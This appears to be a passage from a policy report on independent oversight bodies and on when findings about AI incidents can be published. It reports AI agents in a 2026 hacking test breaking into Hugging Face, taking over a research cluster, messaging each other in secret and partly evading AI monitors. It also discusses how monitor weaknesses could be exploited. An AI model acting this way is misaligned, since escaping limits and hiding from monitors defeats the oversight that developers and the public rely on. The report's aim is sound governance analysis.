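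In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which put some facilities off limits to the board and stopped staff from talking to it until headquarters had told them what to say, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 14*. The order also excluded the safety of the department's own employees and contractors from the board's recommendations.

Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018) reported that the board's Republican and Democratic members objected unanimously. At a hearing, a department official told board member Jessie Hill Roberson that the board had other tools for raising its concerns. Board members replied that issues they raised informally might never become public, according to Defense Daily.

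GAO later found that the order restricted information in ways that the board's statute did not, and that it conflicted with long-standing practice at the Pantex Plant in Texas. The board's staff had been attending certain meetings at the plant, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Congress amended the statute in December 2019 to confirm the board's right of access, but the department could still turn away anyone who lacked a clearance or did not need the information. The department replaced the order in June 2020, but the new version did not settle the dispute, according to Nuclear News' *GAO: Concerns persist on DOE Order 140.1* (2020).

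GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the same law stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired. This also made the board more fragile, because it needs three members for a quorum. The board lost its quorum in October 2023 and again in early 2025, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*. Since October 2025 it has had one member, Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

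The board has lost the power to make the department answer in public. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board would be able to offer "only nonbinding advice", but its formal recommendations were never binding. The board has continued its technical work, and in October 2025 it sent the department a report on the Los Alamos plutonium building (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

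The access problem has also come back. In *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, Neugeboren (2026) reported from Nevada that the board's chair had told Congress over the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), from a campaigning website, made a similar complaint about Los Alamos. So a clear legal right, which Congress had restated only seven years earlier, was not enough to get the documents.

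### Examining Huawei's equipment

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists could examine its products and source code for security flaws. The staff held high-level British clearances, but Huawei employed them and paid for the centre. A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei seemed to be policing itself, and the government set up an oversight board the next year. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Outside auditors checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

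The board published some of the most damaging technical criticism by any government of a supplier, despite what looks like a poor design. In its March 2019 report, it described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The specialists had found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption package, in one product, spread across four versions, some of them old. Any software engineer could recognise this as bad practice, but an attacker would still not know which flaw to use.

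The report also said that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which may have surprised readers who suspected espionage.

The specialists could read the source code but struggled to confirm that it matched the software running in British networks. AI reviewers would likewise have to check that the system they tested matches the product, because a developer can change a model, its tools or its filters after the test.

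Huawei tolerated the criticism because it wanted to keep selling in Britain, and it had no veto over the reports. But the government was criticising a foreign company, and might have been less frank about a British one or about its own agencies. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had cut off Huawei's supply of chips. The board's seventh report, in July 2021, appears to have been its last.

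### Checking the NSA's telephone records

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties during counterterrorism work. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 and placed it inside the White House. In 2007, White House staff made more than 200 changes to its first report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned. Congress then turned the board into an independent agency with access to classified records, but its seats stayed empty for years. Its first full-time chairman took office in May 2013, days before newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA.

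One leak revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Officials had defended the agency's surveillance by citing 54 terrorism cases in which they said it had helped, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The board's members examined the classified details and reported in January 2014 that they had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made "a concrete difference" to the outcome. They also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and published the dissents. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

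A journalist could not have checked those 12 cases, so the review of them is probably the best example of cleared reviewers doing something the public could not. But the board could debate the programme openly only because Snowden had already exposed it. Judges on a secret court and members of the congressional intelligence committees had known about it for years. Cleared reviewers are much more useful to the public when people already know the basic facts and can ask what the reviewers found.

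In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum. Two of them sued. A federal judge ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board still had only one member at the end of 2025. Its staff can publish work in their own name, but the board cannot issue a report without a quorum.

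### Investigating Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest to investigating the kind of incident that AI developers had in 2026. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security filled it with federal officials and experts from private companies. It had no power to demand documents, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board reported on a break-in at Microsoft the previous summer, when hackers linked to China read email from 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary's. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got in in September 2023, but later told the board that it had no evidence for a central part of it. The company did not correct the published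 version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The board was less willing to examine the government. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but it studied a software flaw instead. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had never reviewed the attack. Several of its members worked for agencies that a review would have examined.

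DHS dismissed everyone on the board in January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory committees. At the time, the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks, and it never finished. The department appointed no replacements in the months that followed.

### What Britain's AI institute publishes

AISI, the British testing institute, handles sensitive material and publishes much of what it learns. Its staff go through security vetting and test models under agreements with developers. They published hacking scores for leading American models in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, although the US government now measures similar abilities in a classified process.

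AISI has also been open about its own mistakes. After the July 2026 incident in its testing, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained on October 1 what had changed. AISI had given agents internet access because real attackers have it. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened its controls on that access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It also described the work that remained. Other testers can learn the cause and the remedy from this account, which does not give attackers a method.

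However, AISI was reviewing itself, with help from the NCSC, another part of the same government. No law requires AISI to publish, and developers decide whether to give it their models. The White House's September request to delay sharing new models with Britain showed how easily that access could shrink. CAISI's experience suggests that a practice of publishing can also end quickly once political leaders lose interest in it.

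| Body | Full access | Appointment and funding | Technical skill | Right to publish | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNFSB | Yes in law, but the department has refused documents | President and Senate appoint; Congress funds | Required by law | Yes, though formal recommendations need a quorum | Fixed terms, but presidents can leave seats empty |
| Huawei oversight board | Source code, with doubts about whether it matched installed software | British officials chaired; Huawei had seats and paid for the centre | Strong | Published yearly until 2021 | None |
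| PCLOB | Yes in law, including classified records | President and Senate appoint; Congress funds | Mainly legal | Yes, apart from classified details | Fixed terms, which did not prevent three dismissals |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Voluntary cooperation | DHS appointed and funded | Strong | By the department's practice | None |
| AISI | By agreement with developers | British government | Strong | By its own practice | None in law |

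None of the five meets every condition. The Huawei and Microsoft reports came from two of the boards with the weakest legal protection, so a board can produce a good report without formal independence. Independence seems to matter more for whether another report follows. All three American boards lost most or all of their members in 2025, and to bring this about the President needed only to dismiss people or leave seats empty.

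Congress could make this harder by letting members stay until their successors arrive and letting staff publish technical findings when there is no quorum. Rules on party balance help less than they seem to, because they cap one party's seats but don't require a president to nominate anyone from the other. For example, federal law allows no more than five of the Postal Service's governors to come from one party, but as of July 2026 the Trump administration had put forward only Republicans, according to *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026).

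A ban on dismissals might not survive in court. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while they fought their dismissals, even though the law protected them. Reviewers might be safer at GAO, which works for Congress. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. But intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO's audits, so reviewers there would have trouble getting access to information.

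### Proposals for AI

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Kara writes that the outside work on the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but that it was voluntary and limited and left important questions open. EU rules do not require an independent investigation, and California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

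Some of Kara's other recommendations would make an investigation more likely to succeed. Governments would specify which data developers must keep, so that logs are not deleted before investigators can read them. They would also require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. With these, Transluce might not have had to infer a developer's identity from scattered tags. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and officials would check that they had done so and pass the lessons to other companies. DNFSB lacks that last power, which would have helped Chernobyl's operators.

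The brief's seven recommendations do not specify who would choose the investigators or whether those investigators could publish without the developer's consent. A legislature that adopted the idea would have to decide both. If a developer chose and paid its own investigators, the arrangement would be little better than METR's.

Other proposals would put reviewers inside the laboratories before anything goes wrong. The SAFE AI Act draft would station government evaluators in AI companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with outside testing and a government power to block risky training. An evaluator already in the laboratory in late May might have heard about the OpenAI agents' message board from the team that noticed it, rather than having to reconstruct what people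 knew, as an investigator who arrives in August must.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November and names no author, proposes a more detailed version. National laboratories and several federal agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would check that each company's safeguards matched the hazard level. Their work would be limited to national security. Companies selling AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to report significant safety incidents to the government.

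The framework cites federal oversight of large banks and of nuclear power plants as models, but the two differ in how much they disclose to the public. The NRC keeps inspectors at each power plant and publishes most of their safety findings. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, and the bank may not disclose them without permission. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The public learned this seven weeks later from a Federal Reserve review. The framework promises public hazard levels but gives examiners no right to publish what they find, so as written it is closer to bank oversight. Its examiners would know much more than AISI does, but the public could learn less than it does from AISI.

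Other proposals concern the government's own secret tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the classified threshold and decide which models pass it. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers' money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres and already has contracts with them. They could catch technical errors, but the public would have reason to doubt their independence from the NSA.

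*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for this kind of work in general, on the grounds that publication alone cannot show whether a developer's safety claims are true, since many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory because voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow.

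### Who can get a clearance?

The government under review may also decide who is allowed to review it. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office had to close an inquiry into the role of the department's lawyers in NSA wiretapping because President Bush would not approve the investigators' clearances. The investigators received clearances the following year, under a new attorney general, and reopened the inquiry. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs had headed CISA and sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board. Courts rarely examine whether such decisions were justified.

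Congress could give Senate-confirmed reviewers a legal right to see classified information without a separate clearance, and could set a deadline for clearing their staff. Presidents would probably argue that the Constitution gives them control over classified information. The recent experience of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) also suggests that an agency can withhold the documents anyway.

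Even a cooperative government would struggle to find enough people. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan writes that certified assessors of frontier models do not yet exist as a profession. The people who could do the work are also in demand elsewhere. Of the 18 writers and advisers behind the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

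Citizenship rules shrink the pool further. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, though it grants others limited access in rare cases. MacroPolo, a research group that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some will have become citizens since, so the figure overstates how many the rule would exclude, but the number is probably still large. An American board would also leave out researchers in other countries whose systems the agents reached, such as Australia.

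Reviewers need clearances to examine the NSA's benchmark, agencies' own analyses and incidents on military networks, but not to study a company's own records, as METR's reviewers did under an agreement with OpenAI. A review body could therefore keep a small cleared team for those cases and let a much larger group, including foreign researchers, examine everything else. If it required clearances for all its staff, it would lose many of the best people and encourage officials to treat ordinary company findings as secrets.

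### Will reviewers come to think like the people they review?

Reviewers who work beside the same engineers every day may begin to see problems as those engineers do. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. His report described staff as too deferential to the banks and reluctant to challenge them or their own superiors. These examiners had good access and steady funding, so meeting the first two conditions had not prevented this deference.

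AI evaluators inside a laboratory would face the same pressure, and some would hope for a job there. Moving them between companies every year or two would help, although they would have to learn new systems each time. A rule against working for a company they had recently examined would also help but might deter good candidates. Staff from a rival raise the opposite problem. The deputy chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board worked at Google and stood aside from the Microsoft review.

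Capture does not seem inevitable. Huawei paid the Banbury specialists' salaries, and they still reported its failures. It probably helped that they were writing for a board led by officials who would publish the results and whose own reputations depended on them. Reviewers who report only to the company they examine, or only to the agency that works with it, have no such audience. Publishing dissents also helps protect against capture, because it lets a member who thinks colleagues have been too gentle tell the public.

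### Conclusions without evidence

When a reviewer with a security clearance writes "we have seen the evidence, and the safeguards were adequate", the public has to trust the reviewer, who is sometimes wrong. In 2007 the British parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies reported no evidence that the agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of terrorism suspects to places where they might face torture. In 2018, after seeing far more documents, the committee reported 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations that others proposed. It ended that second inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers involved.

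Criticism from cleared reviewers deserves more weight than reassurance, because they have little reason to invent a fault in the agency that controls their access. An all-clear could mean that nothing was wrong, that the reviewers were too sympathetic, or that nobody showed them the relevant records. An all-clear on an AI model should therefore count for little unless the reviewers also state which records they asked for, which they received, and whether anyone refused to talk to them.

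Reviewers can also publish evidence that reveals no methods, as the Huawei board did when it counted copies of a program. A reviewer of an AI incident could give the number of earlier warnings, the hours between an alarm and a response, and the share of test runs in which the agent went outside its limits. Those figures would let an outside engineer judge whether the reviewer's conclusion was plausible. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach contained many such figures and stated which week it covered.

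## What could be published about an AI incident, and when?

The public has to trust a cleared reviewer only about the parts of a finding that stay secret, so it helps to keep those parts small. Most recent proposals for keeping less secret concern the government's secret testing of models, but much of what they recommend would suit incidents too. Software researchers have also spent decades working out how long to wait before publishing a flaw.

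### The parts of a rule

In August, the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy set out the fullest proposal, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy suggested judging the White House's testing framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will be told. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical findings secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

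One answer to the first question is to publish the threshold and keep the test items secret. American export rules for encryption worked this way. In the 1990s, software with keys of 40 bits or less was much easier to export, and a company could count the bits without knowing how the NSA broke codes. Hacking ability has no similar count. Computing power used in training is easy to measure, but De Mooy would use it only for screening, because a developer can stay just under the limit or add abilities later with training that takes less computing power. Officials could instead describe the ability itself, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help, and keep the network's design secret.

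Londoño also wants "specific, targeted restrictions" instead of a wholly secret process. Londoño adds that published results would help businesses that build on a model tell whether a product failed because the model was at fault or because they had set the model up badly.

De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. When a review leads to a restriction, she wants the public to be told promptly and given the basis for it. Yearly figures would be at least as useful for incidents. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. A count would help show whether they are right, especially if every company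 graded severity in the same way. AI developers have no common scale like the one nuclear regulators have had since 1990.

De Mooy proposes unclassified summaries for Congress. Many American laws already require an agency to report in unclassified form and allow a classified annex, so officials have to start with the version the public can read. An incident law could use the same wording, though the AI Incident Reporting Act does not.

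Under De Mooy's time limit, a developer could release its model when the review period ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. A similar limit could apply to findings, so that a withheld finding would become public on a set date unless someone renewed the secrecy with written reasons. The securities rule on cyberattacks already works much like this. After the first 30-day delay, the Attorney General can allow another 30 days and, in extraordinary cases, a final 60. Any further delay needs a special order from the SEC.

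The last part is an appeal. De Mooy would give developers a written explanation of a decision, a way to get a restriction lifted and an appeal to a different government authority. Victims and researchers would also need an appeal when the decision concerns an incident, because a developer will rarely object when officials keep its failures secret. The appeal would need a deadline, because the existing declassification panel has a backlog. If officials failed to report, De Mooy would require them to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress.

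### What the October guidance adds

The main official advice on publishing AI incidents is for companies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. This order is sensible because the owner of a network that an agent has entered should hear about it before the public does.

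Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The moderator who was deleting agents' pages from the German wiki in June could have used such a channel. The guidance also tells companies to score the severity of incidents, but lists "Incident Severity Scores" as future work. The NSA (2026) strongly encouraged organisations to adopt the practices.

The document is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to mark who may read a warning. RED restricts a warning to named recipients. AMBER lets recipients share it with people in their own organisation and its clients who need it, and GREEN lets them share it with the wider security community. The labels have no legal force, but they allow teams to share a finding with a limited audience without classifying it or requiring readers to have a clearance.

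The details of how to share information about incidents are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, and the report lists this sharing as an area for future work.

### How long software researchers wait

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who reports a software flaw privately to its maker also sets a date for publishing the details. If the maker has done nothing by then, the researcher usually publishes anyway, which gives the maker a strong reason to act. By 2025 the best-known deadlines were:

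| Organisation | Usual wait before publishing details |
|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days |
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters | 90 days if the maker has no fix; otherwise 30 days after the fix; 7 days for an unfixed flaw that attackers are already using |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them | 120 days |

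Makers usually meet these deadlines. Project Zero said in January 2020 that they were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within 90 days.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within a week of reporting it. The announcement gives the maker, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. The details that could be used to exploit the flaw come out months later. An AI incident rule would need a similar schedule.

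Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues proposed extending coordinated disclosure to AI models in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They worried that someone who finds a flaw in a model may have nowhere to report it, and may fear losing their account or being sued. They recommended a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. Every major developer would run a disclosure programme and give legal protection to people who follow the rules. They also wanted a coordination centre to pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

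Companies and governments have adopted parts of this. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who found a general way around its biological safeguards, but participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI could fix the flaws they found without other developers learning about them.

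Legal protection is still patchy in the United States. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined a related group, researchers who use AI models to search for security flaws, and found that none of the ten bills protected them. GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the closest thing to a coordination centre for flaws in models, but it is closed to the academics and hobbyists who find many of them.

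### Sorting the findings from the Hugging Face breach

A publication rule works best if someone applies it to each finding separately. If a finding contains no exploitable detail, the developer or agency warns the people affected, then publishes it within days of confirming it. If it does contain exploitable detail, they publish whatever is still useful without the dangerous part, tell those who can fix the problem, and set a date for releasing the rest. Anything that would still be dangerous after that date goes to independent reviewers, and someone has to justify each extension.

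Decisions about what to publish should also consider who needs the finding. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to public policy purposes. Hoefer lists several uses for AI reports: evaluators learn what real behaviour to test for, standards bodies learn which precautions work, and insurers learn which controls reduce risk. Few of these groups need to know the method of attack to use the reports in these ways.

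The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would sort roughly as follows.

| Layer | Finding | Who needs it | Harm from release | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Agents broke in and reached some datasets and credentials | Hugging Face's users | Very little once the agents are out | At once |
| Basic facts | The agents were OpenAI's and were taking a hacking test | Owners of other systems they may have reached; legislators | Embarrassment, which is not a reason for secrecy | At once |
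| Basic facts | Agents also took over an OpenAI research cluster | Customers, regulators | Could attract attackers while the cluster is exposed | Once OpenAI has secured it |
| Causal | One team saw warnings in May that the leaders of the July response did not know about | Other developers, legislators | Almost none | At once |
| Causal | Agents that should have worked separately were exchanging messages | Other developers and testers | Small, if the description is general | At once |
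| Causal | How the monitoring missed some of their activity | Other developers | Could help an agent evade a similar monitor | General conclusion at once; details after repair |
| Exploitable | The software flaws the agents used | The software's makers, then its users | Others could use the same flaws | After repair |
| Exploitable | The test questions and full record of the attack | Investigators, some researchers | Could spoil the test and provide a method | Kept for cleared readers, with regular review |

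For a company's own records, "cleared readers" can mean reviewers who have signed an agreement with the company.

The companies published most of the basic facts nearly this quickly. The rule would have mattered most for the causal findings, which mostly came out in late August. OpenAI would not have needed a full reconstruction to report that its agents had been exchanging messages without permission. If it had treated the messages as a near miss in late May, it could have reported them before the breach, and other developers could have checked their own systems.

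By October the government was recommending such a check. According to Johnson, the guidance is that testers should search for unauthorised communication through which agents could leave notes and collaborate in secret. This advice helps developers without giving attackers a method, which suggests that OpenAI could safely have published the general finding months earlier.

Early findings may be wrong. Air accident investigators deal with this by publishing a preliminary report, usually within about 30 days, that gives the known facts without deciding the cause. The full explanation often takes a year or more. AI developers could likewise publish dated preliminary findings and correct them openly. This would address much of the Frontier Model Forum's concern that short reporting deadlines leave no time for thorough analysis.

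### A finding that nobody can repair quickly

Suppose the investigators had found a kind of message that AI monitors nearly always miss. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test because there is so much data. The weakness could therefore affect every major developer. Each would have to retrain or replace its monitor, and none could be sure that the new one caught every variation of the message.

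The rule would still release the basic facts and the general conclusion that the monitor had failed. But in this case, the useful part of the causal finding is also the part people could exploit. Another developer who read only that the monitor "missed some messages" would not know what to fix. A public description of those messages would show people how to get past the monitor, and future models might learn this from the published text.

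The developer could share the details privately under an AMBER label, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 2% chance of leaking the finding before the repair, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five organisations and 64% for 50. The 2% is an assumption, but with any similar figure the developer would have to choose between protecting small developers and keeping the finding secret.

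If officials announce that the details must stay secret for another 90 days, attackers can infer that the weakness probably still exists. And if nobody can prove that the repair is complete, officials could keep renewing the secrecy forever.

Secrecy about a finding like this should end when publication would help defenders more than attackers, not when the flaw is repaired. An independent reviewer should apply this test, which comes from Shevlane and Dafoe, at each renewal. Meanwhile, officials can publish advice that doesn't depend on the secret. The October guidance warns companies not to rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, and a developer can act on that without knowing what the monitors miss. The government did much the same with the encryption findings when it told people to change their systems but withheld the methods. This protects people who follow the advice, but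 researchers who want to check it still have to wait.

### Could harmless facts add up to a secret?

In January 2018, a student noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases. No single run would have revealed much. Facts about AI incidents could also reveal more together than separately, and AI models are making such facts easier to combine.

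Officials can reduce this risk by checking a publication as a whole. They could ask a team that has not seen the secret part to work it out from the draft, with help from a frontier model. If the team succeeds, officials should cut more. A failed attempt is only moderately reassuring, because later publications or better models may reveal the secret part.

The objection that combined facts could reveal a secret remains strong when the secret is an intelligence source or an unrepaired weakness. It is weak for most of the Hugging Face findings, because working out a flaw that has already been fixed poses little danger. Officials who use this argument should have to tell a reviewer which secret the combined facts would reveal, because otherwise they could use it to withhold almost anything.

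### What if the deadline comes first?

On January 11, 2015, Project Zero published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month, Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that are close to finishing a fix.

An AI rule can avoid this by requiring a new decision at the deadline instead of automatic publication. The exploitable detail could stay secret a little longer if a reviewer accepts the reasons, while the basic facts and general causes are published on time. This works well for ordinary software, where everyone can see whether a fix exists. Nobody can be sure of the fix for a flaw in a model's behaviour, so the objection still largely applies there.

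### Who controls the summary?

A summary can mislead even if it contains no lies. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, drawn from a secret estimate. The paper dropped many of the phrases that had marked the estimate's conclusions as judgements and left out important dissents. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

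A rule could require summaries to keep the original levels of confidence, include disagreements and state what kind of information is missing. Someone who has read the full report should check the summary against it. American criminal law offers a useful test. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can replace secret evidence with an unclassified summary only if the judge finds that it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the original evidence would. For an AI incident, the reviewer could ask whether another developer would know what to check after reading the summary. This would catch many misleading omissions, though not every subtle change of emphasis.

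Officials can control the story by choosing which findings to summarise and when to release them, which is harder to prevent. The best protection is a second account from someone they do not control. Hugging Face described the breach before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not decide whether the public would hear of it. Governments could preserve this protection by keeping the basic facts of an incident out of nondisclosure agreements and letting victims publish what they learn from their own systems.

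But if the NSA finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, there may be no victim and no public trace. The developer may have signed a nondisclosure agreement or may fear losing the agency's goodwill. An independent reviewer could publish a dissent, but the President may be able to dismiss the reviewer. This objection is still very strong for findings that only the government and one company hold.
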